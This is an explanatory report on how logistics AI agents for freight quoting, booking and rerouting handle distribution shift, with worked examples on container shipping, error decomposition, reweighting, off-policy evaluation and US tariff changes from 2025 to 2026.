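# Logistics AI agents under distribution shift: tariffs, port strikes, booking errors and the limits of past lane data

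## Lanes, exceptions and the agents that handle them

Logistics agents are software systems that take or propose actions on freight shipments, such as quoting prices, booking space on ships, tracking containers and rerouting them when plans change. Most depend in some way on records of earlier shipments, much of which companies organize by lane. A lane is a route between an origin and a destination on which freight moves repeatedly, such as Shanghai to Rotterdam. A new tariff, a dock strike or a booking error can present an agent with a case that the records do not contain. Whether and how the agent fails then depends partly on what kind of software it is and how it acquired its information about past shipments.

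Companies only recently began to let such software act. According to Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, predictive tools flagged problems for years while people interpreted the warnings and did the work across separate systems. Agents can now go from detection to action within set limits. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software of this sort. Johnson (2025), writing in the trade paper *Journal of Commerce*, found agents in nearly every platform that shippers use. Some extract tracking updates from phone calls, some book shipments at agreed rates, and some watch for changes in vessel schedules, which people used to find by periodically checking carriers' websites.

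### One container from Shanghai to Rotterdam

In an invented example, a furniture maker near Shanghai has sold a full container of garden chairs to an importer in the Netherlands. The maker is the shipper, and the importer is the consignee, the party entitled to receive the goods. The steps in the example are those of the container trade in general, as Sun and Macharis (2022) describe them in *Container Operations*.

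Like many shippers, the furniture maker hires a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport on ships it does not own. The forwarder adds up the cost of inland transport, port charges, document and handling fees, and ocean freight (a basic rate plus surcharges), then decides what price to quote. The shipper accepts or rejects the quote.

The two then sign a letter of instruction that names the port of loading, the port of destination, the consignee, the goods, their weight and volume, and the price. The forwarder sends a booking request to the carrier, the company that runs the ships. In DCSA's *Industry Blueprint 2026.Q1* (2026), a map of the trade's processes from a standards body for container shipping, the carrier checks the request against its prices, its free capacity, the containers it has at hand and any special needs of the cargo. It plans the route and confirms the booking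 only after these checks. Dangerous goods go through further checks on the ship's certificate, the space on every leg and the rules of each port.

A mistake at this point can affect later stages of the shipment. A booking error is a wrong, missing or contradictory entry in a shipment's booking or papers, such as a weight of 0.8 tonnes where the packing list gives 8, or the wrong port of destination. The carrier's review should stop a request with an empty field, but it is less likely to stop one that names a real port on a real service when the chairs are going somewhere else.

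The confirmation gives a time and place to collect an empty container. A trucking company hauls it to the factory, the shipper loads and seals it, and the truck delivers it to the terminal before the carrier's cut-off. The shipper, or an agent acting for it, files the export declaration before, during or after loading, and customs officers decide whether to inspect the goods or release them. Once the container is aboard, the carrier issues the bill of lading, which establishes who may claim the goods at the destination. An error in the consignee's name may therefore cause no trouble until the container reaches Rotterdam.

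At sea the carrier decides nearly everything, including the route, the speed and which port calls to skip. *Beyond the Next Port* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that captains tend to slow down when they hear that the port ahead is crowded, because they would only have to queue there. Some services run straight through to Europe, but this container changes ships at Singapore, a step called transshipment. The carrier and the terminal together determine whether it makes the connection.

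A rolled container is one that the carrier leaves off its planned vessel and moves to a later one. Maersk's *What does rolled cargo mean?* gives one cause, a ship that has run out of capacity. DHL's *Rolled Cargo* lists overbooking, skipped port calls, problems with the vessel's weight, customs trouble, missed cut-offs and faulty documents. The longer list is more useful because the remedy depends on the cause, which an agent cannot tell from the status "rolled" alone. If the ship was full, the carrier rebooks the container itself. Maersk's *If I select Rollable how many times will my cargo get rolled?* says the container usually goes on the next available vessel but does not guarantee it. *Container rollover*, a guide from the online container marketplace Container xChange, says the new sailing is typically a week later and that transshipped containers run a higher risk of being rolled.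 If the documents were faulty, waiting does not help. The customer pays for the change, and DHL advises fixing the documents before the date of the next voyage.

At Rotterdam, the terminal uses the ship's manifest and stowage plan to plan the unloading, and the carrier sends the importer an arrival notice. Under DCSA's standards, the carrier verifies customs clearance, payment or credit, the required references and documents, and the terminal's approval before releasing the container. Either the carrier or the importer's side arranges customs clearance, as they have agreed, and customs officers decide whether the goods may enter and what duty is owed. The importer then chooses a trucking company, which collects the container and later returns it empty.

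An exception is a shipment event that departs from the plan and needs a decision. A ship docking six hours late is not an exception by itself, but it becomes one if a container misses its connection at Singapore and someone has to decide what to do next. Most exceptions are familiar. A forwarder on a busy lane has dealt with many rolled containers, and DCSA has standard process flows for a carrier that rejects a request or declines a booking it had already confirmed. The question of whether past data is still useful arises for the smaller group of exceptions with no close precedent.

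What an agent can do also depends on whom it acts for. A forwarder's agent can rebook the container, correct its papers or warn the importer, but it cannot hold a ship at Singapore and may never learn why the carrier left the container behind.

### Three kinds of logistics agent

The simplest kind of agent is a forecasting model with rules. The model predicts, for instance, when the chairs will arrive, and a rule proposes another sailing if the predicted date is more than three days past the promised one. Liu and colleagues built a forecaster that could serve in such an agent. Each row of their data gives a pair of ports, a departure time, a vessel and a sailing time. Three sample rows for Hong Kong to Singapore in January 2021 show sailing times of 120, 105 and 95 hours. The model learns to predict sailing times on later voyages from sequences of such times, the number of ships at the destination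 port, the size of the vessel and the name of its carrier. Past voyages affect the predictions through the fitted weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions match the record as closely as possible. The past also affects the agent's actions through the fixed threshold in the rule, since "three days" reflects somebody's judgement of what used to be normal on the lane.

Liu and colleagues also removed from their data every voyage whose duration exceeded the 97.5th percentile for its pair of ports, because they attributed such durations to misidentified port calls or unexpected incidents at sea. This is a reasonable way to get good predictions for ordinary voyages, but it excludes the longest voyages, where one would expect to find many of the exceptions. They also stop measuring sailing time when a ship enters the anchorage of the destination port, so days spent waiting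 there during a port strike do not count.

A control policy maps a situation directly to an action. Developers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions over many simulated episodes and shifts towards those that score better. The examples closest to freight involve stock and ship loading, and hardly any involve bookings. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy that decides how much of each product to order for the warehouses of Tmall, Alibaba's online shop. Training replays past demand but lets the policy place different orders from those placed at the time. In one internal test, the training set held 50,000 product histories of 90 days each, from July to September 2024. Alibaba aims to retrain about every month and a half on the latest 90 days, so the training episodes cover a short and fairly recent period.

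The replay makes the simplifying assumption that each order arrives after a fixed number of days. Xie and colleagues warn that the policy may keep too little stock where delivery times are highly random, but they report that it did well in live use, where delivery times varied. Compared with a simulation of the previous software for April 2025, the policy cut the average time that stock sat in the warehouse that month by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts.

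Some policies learn from simulated demand instead of historical records. *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (2025) trains one for master stowage planning, the rough allocation of cargo to parts of a ship. The policy earned about 90% of the profit of a much slower planning method that had the same information. It was trained on voyages with four ports and also worked on voyages with up to ten, though its share of the attainable revenue fell as the voyages grew longer. The policy therefore depends on what the simulator's designers assumed about demand.

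A language-model agent is built on a general model that a technology company has trained on a very large body of text. The model chooses each step and carries it out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a tracking feed or placing an order. The firm using the agent seldom trains the model on its own shipments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen used a model without further training, five fine-tuned one on examples at least some of the time, and one used reinforcement learning. Teams said that further training takes a lot of work and that a new version of the underlying model can undo it. The 2025 interviews covered several sectors and drew partly on the researchers' own contacts, so they are only a rough guide to freight.

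Logistics agents receive lane history mostly as text. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulated ordering task, the agent reads in its instructions that goods take about three weeks via Suez and about four around the Cape of Good Hope, then places orders through a tool. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty language-model shippers in a simulated freight market choose among twenty carriers using displayed prices, customer ratings and their own transaction histories. At JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, the planning agent in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (2025) breaks a request into smaller tasks and calls or writes tools for them, retrieving relevant data as needed.

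Agents can also draw on past experience through written procedures. A company's written steps for handling a given kind of case are called a standard operating procedure (SOP), and they reflect somebody's conclusions about which cases come up and what works. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes sample instructions for a parcel-tracking agent that may explain a delay but may not reroute, cancel or rebook anything, and that must send disputes to the carrier's customer service.

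General training also affects which carriers agents choose. In the simulated market of Ezaki and colleagues, the agents running on OpenAI's models sent 34 to 38 of their 50 loads to the same carrier on the first day, before any shipper had a history. Part of this must come from the list of carriers, since a simple scoring formula also concentrated loads on a few of them.

The phrase "trained on past lane behaviour" fits forecasting models and control policies much better than it fits language-model agents. To update a forecasting model's predictions for the Suez route, a company has to refit it on new voyages, which must first take place. Someone can update a language-model agent by editing a sentence in the text it is given, but until then the agent keeps using the old figure.

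*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes an exception, a language model trained further by reinforcement learning on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a four-stage supply chain. The result is close to a control policy, though the episodes are simulated and don't come from any firm's lanes. Mixed systems are probably more common. Johnson reports one in which agents collect tracking updates that are then used to predict arrival times. A language-model agent that consults such predictions is affected by what the forecaster learned and by what its makers filtered out of the data. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), a survey, favours independent feasibility checks on freight plans, and developers who follow it reintroduce fixed limits around the language model.

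### Words for a gap between the record and the case

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or tune a system and the cases it handles in use. It occurs, for example, if the forwarder's arrival model was trained on a year in which most containers sailed directly to Rotterdam, and most now change ships at Singapore. The narrower terms vary in meaning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes of case, whereas *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses it for a change in how outcomes depend on cases. The second sense applies below.

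*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of cases while the relation between a case and its outcome stays the same. Suppose the forwarder wins a battery maker as a customer, so dangerous goods make up a larger share of its bookings. The carrier still takes as long to check each dangerous goods booking as before. A model that learned little about dangerous goods will make more mistakes overall, even though what it learned is still true.

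Under concept shift, the same case leads to a different outcome or calls for a different action. For example, an importer brings in the same chairs through the same port with the same papers as last month, but owes more duty because a new tariff has taken effect. A quote that was right last month is now wrong, and no field in the booking shows why.

Support is the set of situations that appear in the past data. If no Rotterdam terminal stopped work for a week during the years on record, a week-long stoppage lies outside the support. A model will still produce an arrival date for the chairs, but the past data place no constraint on whether that date is right. Chen and Xia therefore treat a mismatch of supports as a problem in its own right.

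Which label applies can depend on which variables the data include. Suppose the carrier starts sending ships around the Cape. If the data record the route and contain enough earlier Cape voyages, this is a covariate shift, because the mix of routes has changed. If the data record the route but contain no earlier Cape voyages, the new voyages fall outside the support. Liu and colleagues' inputs include the ports, the vessel and the carrier but not the route, so in their data the change would look like concept shift, with a longer sailing time between the same two ports.

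An agent abstains when it chooses not to decide a case itself, and it escalates when it passes that case to a person. If a booking gives 0.8 tonnes and the packing list gives 8, an agent could pick the likelier figure and carry on, or it could abstain and send both documents to the forwarder's staff. Pan and colleagues found a similar practice outside freight, where some teams have a second language model score the confidence of each answer and send the low-scoring answers to experts. The experts also check a random sample of the high-scoring answers, which gives them some chance of catching errors that the scores missed.

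## Why a model fitted to past shipments fails when conditions change

Training fits a model as closely as possible to past shipments, but its error on later shipments depends on the mix of shipments and how accurate the model is on each kind. Either can change even if the model stays the same.

### Error as an average over cases

The standard definitions appear in a 2009 textbook by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. A model's expected error is its average loss over the cases it will meet, where the loss is a number for how wrong one answer is. With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, expected error is simply the share of wrong answers. If shipments fall into a limited number of kinds, it is a sum:

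expected error = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Here p(x) is the share of shipments of kind x, and e(x) is the model's average error on that kind. Developers cannot observe every shipment the model will be used on, so they minimise the same average over past shipments and hope that later ones resemble them.

In this sum, covariate shift changes the shares p(x) but not the errors e(x). Concept shift changes the errors, for instance when the meaning of the labels changes, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes. If a forwarder used to count a container as late after one day and now does so only after three days, a model trained on the old label will still flag containers that no longer count as late.

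*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) limits the term covariate shift to problems in which the inputs help cause the outcome, as a booking's route and vessel help determine the arrival date. An agent that works out why a carrier left a container behind has to infer a cause from its effects, the tracking messages. The paper uses the term prior probability shift for a change in how common the causes are. If customs trouble becomes ten times as common but produces the same messages as before, a message that used to point to a full ship may now point to customs.

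When the mix of cases and the errors both change, the rise in expected error splits into two parts. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give a formula for the split. In the notation above, with q(x) for the new shares and e′(x) for the new errors, it is:

new error − old error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · e(x) + Σ q(x) · [e′(x) − e(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the new mix at the old error rates, and the second is the effect of the new error rates under the new mix.

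Suppose a model is right on 98% of ordinary shipments and 50% of exceptions, and exceptions make up 2% of cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 50%, or 97.0%. If a port strike raises exceptions to 30% of cases, all of the same kinds as before, accuracy falls to 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 50%, or 83.6%. The share of wrong answers rises from about 3% to more than 16%, even though the model is as accurate on each kind of shipment as before.

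Suppose the strike also makes containers that catch their sailings wait longer for a truck, so the model's accuracy on these ordinary shipments drops to 90%.

| Conditions | Share of exceptions | Right on ordinary shipments | Right on exceptions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 2% | 98% | 50% | 97.0% |
| More exceptions | 30% | 98% | 50% | 83.6% |
| More exceptions and concept shift | 30% | 90% | 50% | 78.0% |

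The new mix accounts for 13.4 of the 19.0 points lost, and the concept shift for 5.6. This split depends partly on the order of calculation. If we calculate the concept shift first, under the old mix, it accounts for 7.8 points and the new mix for 11.2.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of weakness for years. Singh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference may not matter much by itself, even if the model is far less accurate for some group of patients. In the freight example, a model that got every exception wrong would still have scored 96.0% before the strike.

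The 50% accuracy on exceptions is also the least certain number in the example. Among 1,000 past shipments there would be about 20 exceptions, and 10 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. If exceptions made up 30% of cases, overall accuracy could therefore be between about 78% and 90%, even without any concept shift.

### Reweighting past cases

If a company knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for the change without waiting for new outcomes. The method goes back to the paper that introduced the term covariate shift, Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, from 2000. Each past case counts in proportion to its new frequency divided by its old one. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) sets out the identity behind the method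 for squared errors. For the sum above it reads:

Σ q(x) · e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · e(x)

In the example, each past exception gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and each ordinary shipment gets a weight of 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71. With these weights, the model's accuracy on the old record is 83.6%. The forwarder could have calculated this part of the drop in accuracy in advance if it had known that exceptions would rise to 30% and would be of the same kinds as before.

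Weighting past cases unequally reduces the effective sample size, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues give as n² / Σ w², where n is the number of past cases and w is the weight of each. For 1,000 shipments with the weights above, the effective sample size is 200, because 20 exceptions carry 30% of the total weight.

Large weights make an estimate unstable, so statisticians often reduce them. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes one method, raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the weight of an exception in the example falls from 15 to about 3.9, and the effective sample size rises from 200 to about 820. But exceptions then carry less than 9% of the total weight instead of 30%, and the estimated accuracy is 93.9%, ten points too high. The best λ depends on things the company usually does not know, including how severe the shift is.

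A cap on the weights has a similar effect. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) reports tests in which the overlap between old and new cases was reduced step by step. Reweighting still gave much better estimates than using no weights. But when the overlap was severely reduced, tight caps kept the effective sample large only by ruling out the weights that the correction needed, so a large effective sample does not show that the correction has worked.

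Reweighting past shipments cannot help when a kind of case is missing from the record. If the record contains no week-long stoppage at Rotterdam, p(x) is zero for such stoppages, so the ratio q(x) / p(x) is undefined and there is no past shipment to weight. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call reweighting "impossible" in this situation, because the error on the missing cases could be anything. Suppose such stoppages become 10% of cases and the model stays 97.0% accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 87.3% to 97.3%, and more data from the old conditions would not narrow that range. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that nobody can consistently estimate the error under the new conditions without further assumptions.

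Developers also use weights to refit the model so that it does better on cases that have become common. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), with enough data the weights improve only a misspecified model, meaning one too simple to express the true relation. A model flexible enough to fit both ordinary shipments and exceptions learns the same relation with or without the weights. Amos Storkey gives a related example in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for someone with a given habit, so a correct model of that risk needs no adjustment.

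Reweighting past shipments does not help under concept shift, because their outcomes are out of date. Quotes from before a tariff do not include the new duty, and reweighting them cannot add it.

The remedies differ, so it helps to know which change caused a loss. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the loss into three parts, comparing old and new outcomes only on cases that are common in both periods or places. To find those cases, they train a classifier to tell old from new and give the most weight to the cases it cannot place with confidence. In their example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland.

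If Maryland just has more of the people whose outcomes the model always predicted poorly, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If similar people have different chances of being employed in the two states, the developers need new outcomes from Maryland or an extra variable that explains the difference. If Maryland has kinds of people who are mostly missing from West Virginia, the developers need to collect data on them. Liu and colleagues' arrival forecaster doesn't include the route among its inputs, so adding it is the obvious first fix when ships move from Suez to the Cape.

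In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside problems in which both the mix of cases and their outcomes change, which they considered impossible to solve. The decompositions by Singh and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues cover these problems, but they diagnose a drop in performance only after it has happened, and they need outcomes from the new conditions. On a six-week voyage, the first of those outcomes arrives six weeks after the change.

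### Choices that nobody made

A forecasting model needs a record of what happened, but a policy also needs information about what would have happened after other choices, which no company has on record. If a forwarder's staff always wait for the next sailing when a carrier rolls a container, the forwarder may have hundreds of results for waiting and none for moving the cargo to another carrier.

*Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from Amazon's work on where to keep stock. Under the current policy, ten units of a product sit in New York and none in Los Angeles. Customers in Los Angeles then order four units, which cross the country at high cost, leaving six in New York. With five units in each city, the same orders would have shipped locally and cheaply, leaving five units in New York and one in Los Angeles. If a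 company has always kept its stock in New York, its data contain only the results of doing so, and a model that learns from them may misjudge what spreading the stock would do, no matter how many years the data cover.

The problem is smaller when an agent only decides how much to buy for the whole country. A developer can then replay past demand, as Xie and colleagues did at Alibaba, if the company's purchases do not affect what customers want. Replay stops working once the agent chooses where to keep the stock, because local stock allows an earlier delivery date, which changes the chance that a customer buys.

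Savorgnan and colleagues propose to produce the missing results by simulation. Their method replays each past visit to a product page, works out the delivery date that the new stock would have allowed, estimates whether the visitor would have ordered, and passes the order to Amazon's software for choosing a warehouse. The simulation has to cover all products together because a box often holds several, and its cost depends on the combination. In preliminary results, forecasts trained on data from 50,000 products between July 2022 and December 2023 did far better in the first half of 2024 than a rule that ships from the nearest warehouse with stock. These results cover only familiar conditions, because Amazon's usual placements produced the data for both periods.

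The general theory of the problem comes from online recommendation and search. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study the usual way of scoring a new policy on old logs:

estimated score = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · r

Here r is the result of a logged action a in case x, π is the probability that the new policy takes that action, and π₀ is the probability that the old policy took it. If staff moved 10% of rolled containers to another carrier and the new policy would move 50%, each logged move counts five times. An action that the old policy never took has no logged results, so it adds nothing to the score.

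An estimate that adds nothing for actions absent from the logs can make a bad policy look good. In Sachdeva and colleagues' illustration, scores run from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time, all of which would score −1. The estimate then omits 0.6 of the loss, so the bad policy also appears to average −0.1. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not separate the two policies, because the error comes from the missing actions and not from noise.

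The paper compares three ways to handle actions that don't appear in the logs. The first is to forbid them all, which is safe but rules out the best action if nobody ever took it. The second is to have a model guess their results, which works only as well as the model does. The third, which the paper reports as particularly effective, is to consider only policies that seldom take untried actions.

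*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses logged cases near the thresholds of fixed rules. If a forwarder rebooks every container with a predicted delay of more than three days, containers at 2.9 and 3.1 days are nearly alike but only the second is rebooked, so a developer can compare their results. This gives little guidance on a container with a predicted delay of two weeks. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) instead tries the actions missing from the logs live, in as few trials as possible, and uses the logs for the rest. In freight, each trial would involve a customer's cargo, and a strike may end before the developer has run enough trials.

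### Errors over a workflow

The calculations so far treat each case as a single decision, but a shipment requires many. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. Its chance of completing ten steps without error is about 90% if it is 99% accurate at each step, and about 60% if it is 95% accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the task length an agent can complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 14 at 95%.

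Distribution shift can cause many more shipment workflows to fail even when it lowers accuracy on each step only modestly. An agent that is 99% accurate per step on familiar bookings and 95% accurate on unfamiliar ones will fail about one in ten ten-step workflows for the familiar bookings and four in ten for the unfamiliar ones.

The formula's assumptions can make it underestimate or overestimate an agent's reliability. If a carrier's review corrects half of an agent's wrong entries, a step that is 99% accurate becomes in effect 99.5% accurate, and the chance of getting ten such steps right is about 95%. But one mistake can also cause others. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, points out that an early error changes the situation in which an agent makes later decisions, creating a distribution shift that the agent itself caused. An agent that has entered the wrong port of destination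 will then look up the wrong customs rules and choose among the wrong sailings.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the models had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model's chance of getting the whole sequence right fell below half within 15 turns.

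The researchers then edited the history of earlier turns to include wrong answers. The more wrong answers they added, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger models. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and the strongest one tested in 2025, a version of GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The effect of earlier mistakes therefore applies mainly to models that answer without reasoning first. The test task, adding numbers, is also much simpler than handling a customs hold.

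*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently as "a useful null model", not an established law. It reads the evidence as showing that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what makes a run go badly. If so, a forwarder's failures are unlikely to be small errors scattered across many shipments.

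### Data that an agent shapes itself

An agent's actions also affect the data its owner will later use to judge or refit it. In *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021), people adapt to a model's decisions, so the distribution of later cases depends on the model in use. A company that replaces the model therefore also changes the cases, and the weight q(x) / p(x) changes with them. For instance, a quoting agent that gives low prices to shipments under a certain declared weight may soon receive many bookings just under that limit.

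Agents' own choices can make past shipment data misleading, even if no one is adapting on purpose. A rerouting agent that avoids Singapore after one bad month gets no new data on connections there, so the company can't learn from its own records that the port has recovered. If many forwarders' agents respond to the same delay by picking the same alternative ship, the ship fills up and the choice turns out worse than past bookings suggested. In a simulation by Ezaki and colleagues, most shippers chose the same carrier on the first day, which suggests that language-model agents could crowd onto the same ship, though nobody had told those shippers of a disruption.

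### What the theory does not prove

These results show that an agent's records alone cannot establish how well it will do on a case outside them. They do not prove that it must fail. The limit on estimating error for cases the records don't cover applies only without further assumptions, and much of what people know about shipping would count as one.

Sailing time is roughly distance divided by speed. A model that contains this relation can estimate a voyage around the Cape even if its data include no Cape voyages. A route of 14,000 nautical miles at 14 knots takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Storkey argues in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book that covariate shift does not harm a model that correctly captures how cases cause outcomes. In the same book, David Corfield stresses how much people rely on background knowledge, especially of robust causal mechanisms, when they carry expectations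 from one setting to another. Storkey also warns that a model can predict well while conditions are stable without having captured the causes. Good past performance on a lane therefore does not show that the model will stay accurate when conditions change.

A language-model agent's general training text may also cover strikes at other ports, which gives the agent more to draw on than one forwarder's lane data. Few forwarders could find out what that text contained, so it is hard for them to tell which exceptions are new to the agent.

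An agent that can read the official notice of a tariff can apply the new rate to the first booking after the tariff takes effect. In statistical terms, the notice is an extra input variable that lets the agent distinguish bookings made before the tariff from otherwise identical ones made after it. The agent can still miss the notice, get the starting date wrong or apply the wrong rate to the goods.

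## What tariffs, port strikes and booking errors do to shipping data

A real event can cause covariate shift, concept shift or a case outside the support, depending on how it affects the records an agent uses. Well-documented examples from US trade since 2024 include a long run of tariff changes, a strike that closed 14 ports at once, and inspection figures on faulty cargo declarations.

### US tariffs from April 2025 to December 2026

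In *Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions*, Hammond and Burkhart (2026) of the Congressional Research Service use official documents to list the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025. He imposed the broadest ones under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate trade in a declared emergency. Most of the new tariffs applied on top of one another, so an importer could owe several on the same product.

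Importers of Chinese goods already owed a 20% emergency tariff linked to fentanyl when a second, "reciprocal" tariff began on April 5, 2025, at 10% for nearly every country. The president raised the reciprocal rate on Chinese goods to 84% on April 8 and to 125% on April 9, which brought the total to 145% from April 10. After talks with China, he cut the reciprocal rate to 10% on May 14, which lowered the total to 30%. On November 10 he halved the fentanyl tariff, and the total fell to 20%.

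Higher rates for other countries took effect on April 9, but the president suspended them for 90 days starting April 10. He later extended the suspension to August 1, and revised rates of 10% to 41% took effect on August 7.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law does not authorize tariffs (Covington, 2026). The president replaced the emergency tariffs with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends it, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026). On May 7, the US Court of International Trade ruled that the new tariff was also unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, and the tariff stayed in place until it expired in July.

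New duties began as it expired. On July 23, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) announced duties on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour, using Section 301 of the same act, which deals with unfair foreign practices. Mondaq's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed On 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026) puts these economies' share of US imports above 99%. Since July 24, the US has charged an extra 12.5% on top of ordinary duty for most goods from China and Vietnam, and an extra 10% for most goods from 17 other partners, including India and Mexico.

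These duties were still in force in early December 2026, alongside separate national-security duties on steel, cars and some other products. They may not last in their present form. Avalara's *How 2026 tariffs will impact global trade* (2026) reports that 25 states and two businesses have challenged them in court. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that on November 25 USTR proposed further duties on 14 economies, with hearings starting on January 25, 2027. The main proposed rates are up to 20% for China and up to 35% for Vietnam, and both would include the 12.5% already in place.

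### What the changes did to one purchase

Suppose an importer can buy the same container of goods for $40,000 in China or $44,000 in Vietnam, and that no exemption or other special duty applies. The table adds the duties described above to the price and leaves out freight and ordinary customs duty. The 20% rate for Vietnam from August 2025 is from Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), which compares old and proposed rates.

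| From | Added duty, China | Added duty, Vietnam | Cost from China | Cost from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 5, 2025 | 30% | 10% | $52,000 | $48,400 |
| April 10, 2025 | 145% | 10% | $98,000 | $48,400 |
| May 14, 2025 | 30% | 10% | $52,000 | $48,400 |
| August 7, 2025 | 30% | 20% | $52,000 | $52,800 |
| November 10, 2025 | 20% | 20% | $48,000 | $52,800 |
| February 24, 2026 | 10% | 10% | $44,000 | $48,400 |
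| July 24, 2026 | 12.5% | 12.5% | $45,000 | $49,500 |
| Proposed, not in force | up to 20% | up to 35% | $48,000 | $59,400 |

This is concept shift, because the landed cost of the same goods (the full cost of getting them to the buyer, including duty) changes seven times. In the example, China becomes the cheaper source on August 7, 2025, because the duty on Vietnamese goods rises that day while the duty on Chinese goods stays the same. An agent with data on only the China lane would have no sign that the better choice had changed.

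The gap on that date is only $800, so a rise of that size in freight prices could also have erased it. Arroyo, the chief strategy officer of the freight-booking company Freightos, counts eleven swings of $800 or more in three years in the company's index of freight prices between China and the US. He attributes the volatility to ships avoiding the Red Sea, low water in the Panama Canal and labour disputes as well as tariffs, so his count does not isolate the effect of tariffs on freight rates.

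An agent given the new tariff rate can calculate the duty, even at 145%, but it is much harder to predict how many importers will cancel, wait or change suppliers at that rate. The rate lasted 34 days, and many of the containers that cleared customs during that time presumably belonged to importers who could not wait.

Trade volumes changed too. Chinese exports to the US fell 22% between February 2025 and January 2026, according to International Monetary Fund figures that the news agency IANS cites in *China extends suspension of 24 pc tariffs on US imports, port fees* (2026). For a forwarder with customers on many lanes, this fall adds a covariate shift to the concept shift, because a smaller share of its shipments now comes from China.

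An annual figure also hides the timing of orders. Delaying clearance of the container in the example from May 13 to May 14 saved the importer $46,000. The truce that began on May 14 had a 90-day limit, which gave importers a reason to bring goods in before it ended. Such rushes make one month look unusually busy and the next quiet, even if shoppers are buying as much as ever. If a demand model treats the busy month as a rise in demand, the importer will order too much.

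### Other ways the tariffs changed the record

For small parcels, both the cost and the best way of shipping changed. Hammond and Burkhart explain that goods worth up to $800 used to enter the US without duty under the "de minimis" exemption. A seller could avoid duty by posting goods straight to customers instead of sending a container to an American warehouse. The president ended the exemption for China on May 2, 2025, and for all countries on August 29. The duty on a $50 item posted from China was zero on May 1, $60 from May 2 under the 120% rate for postal items, and $27 from May 14 under a 54% rate.

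The Supreme Court's ruling has not restored the exemption so far. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the trade court upheld ending the exemption, even though that move rested on the same emergency law. An agent that assumed the ruling brought back the rules of early 2025 would apply the wrong rules to these parcels.

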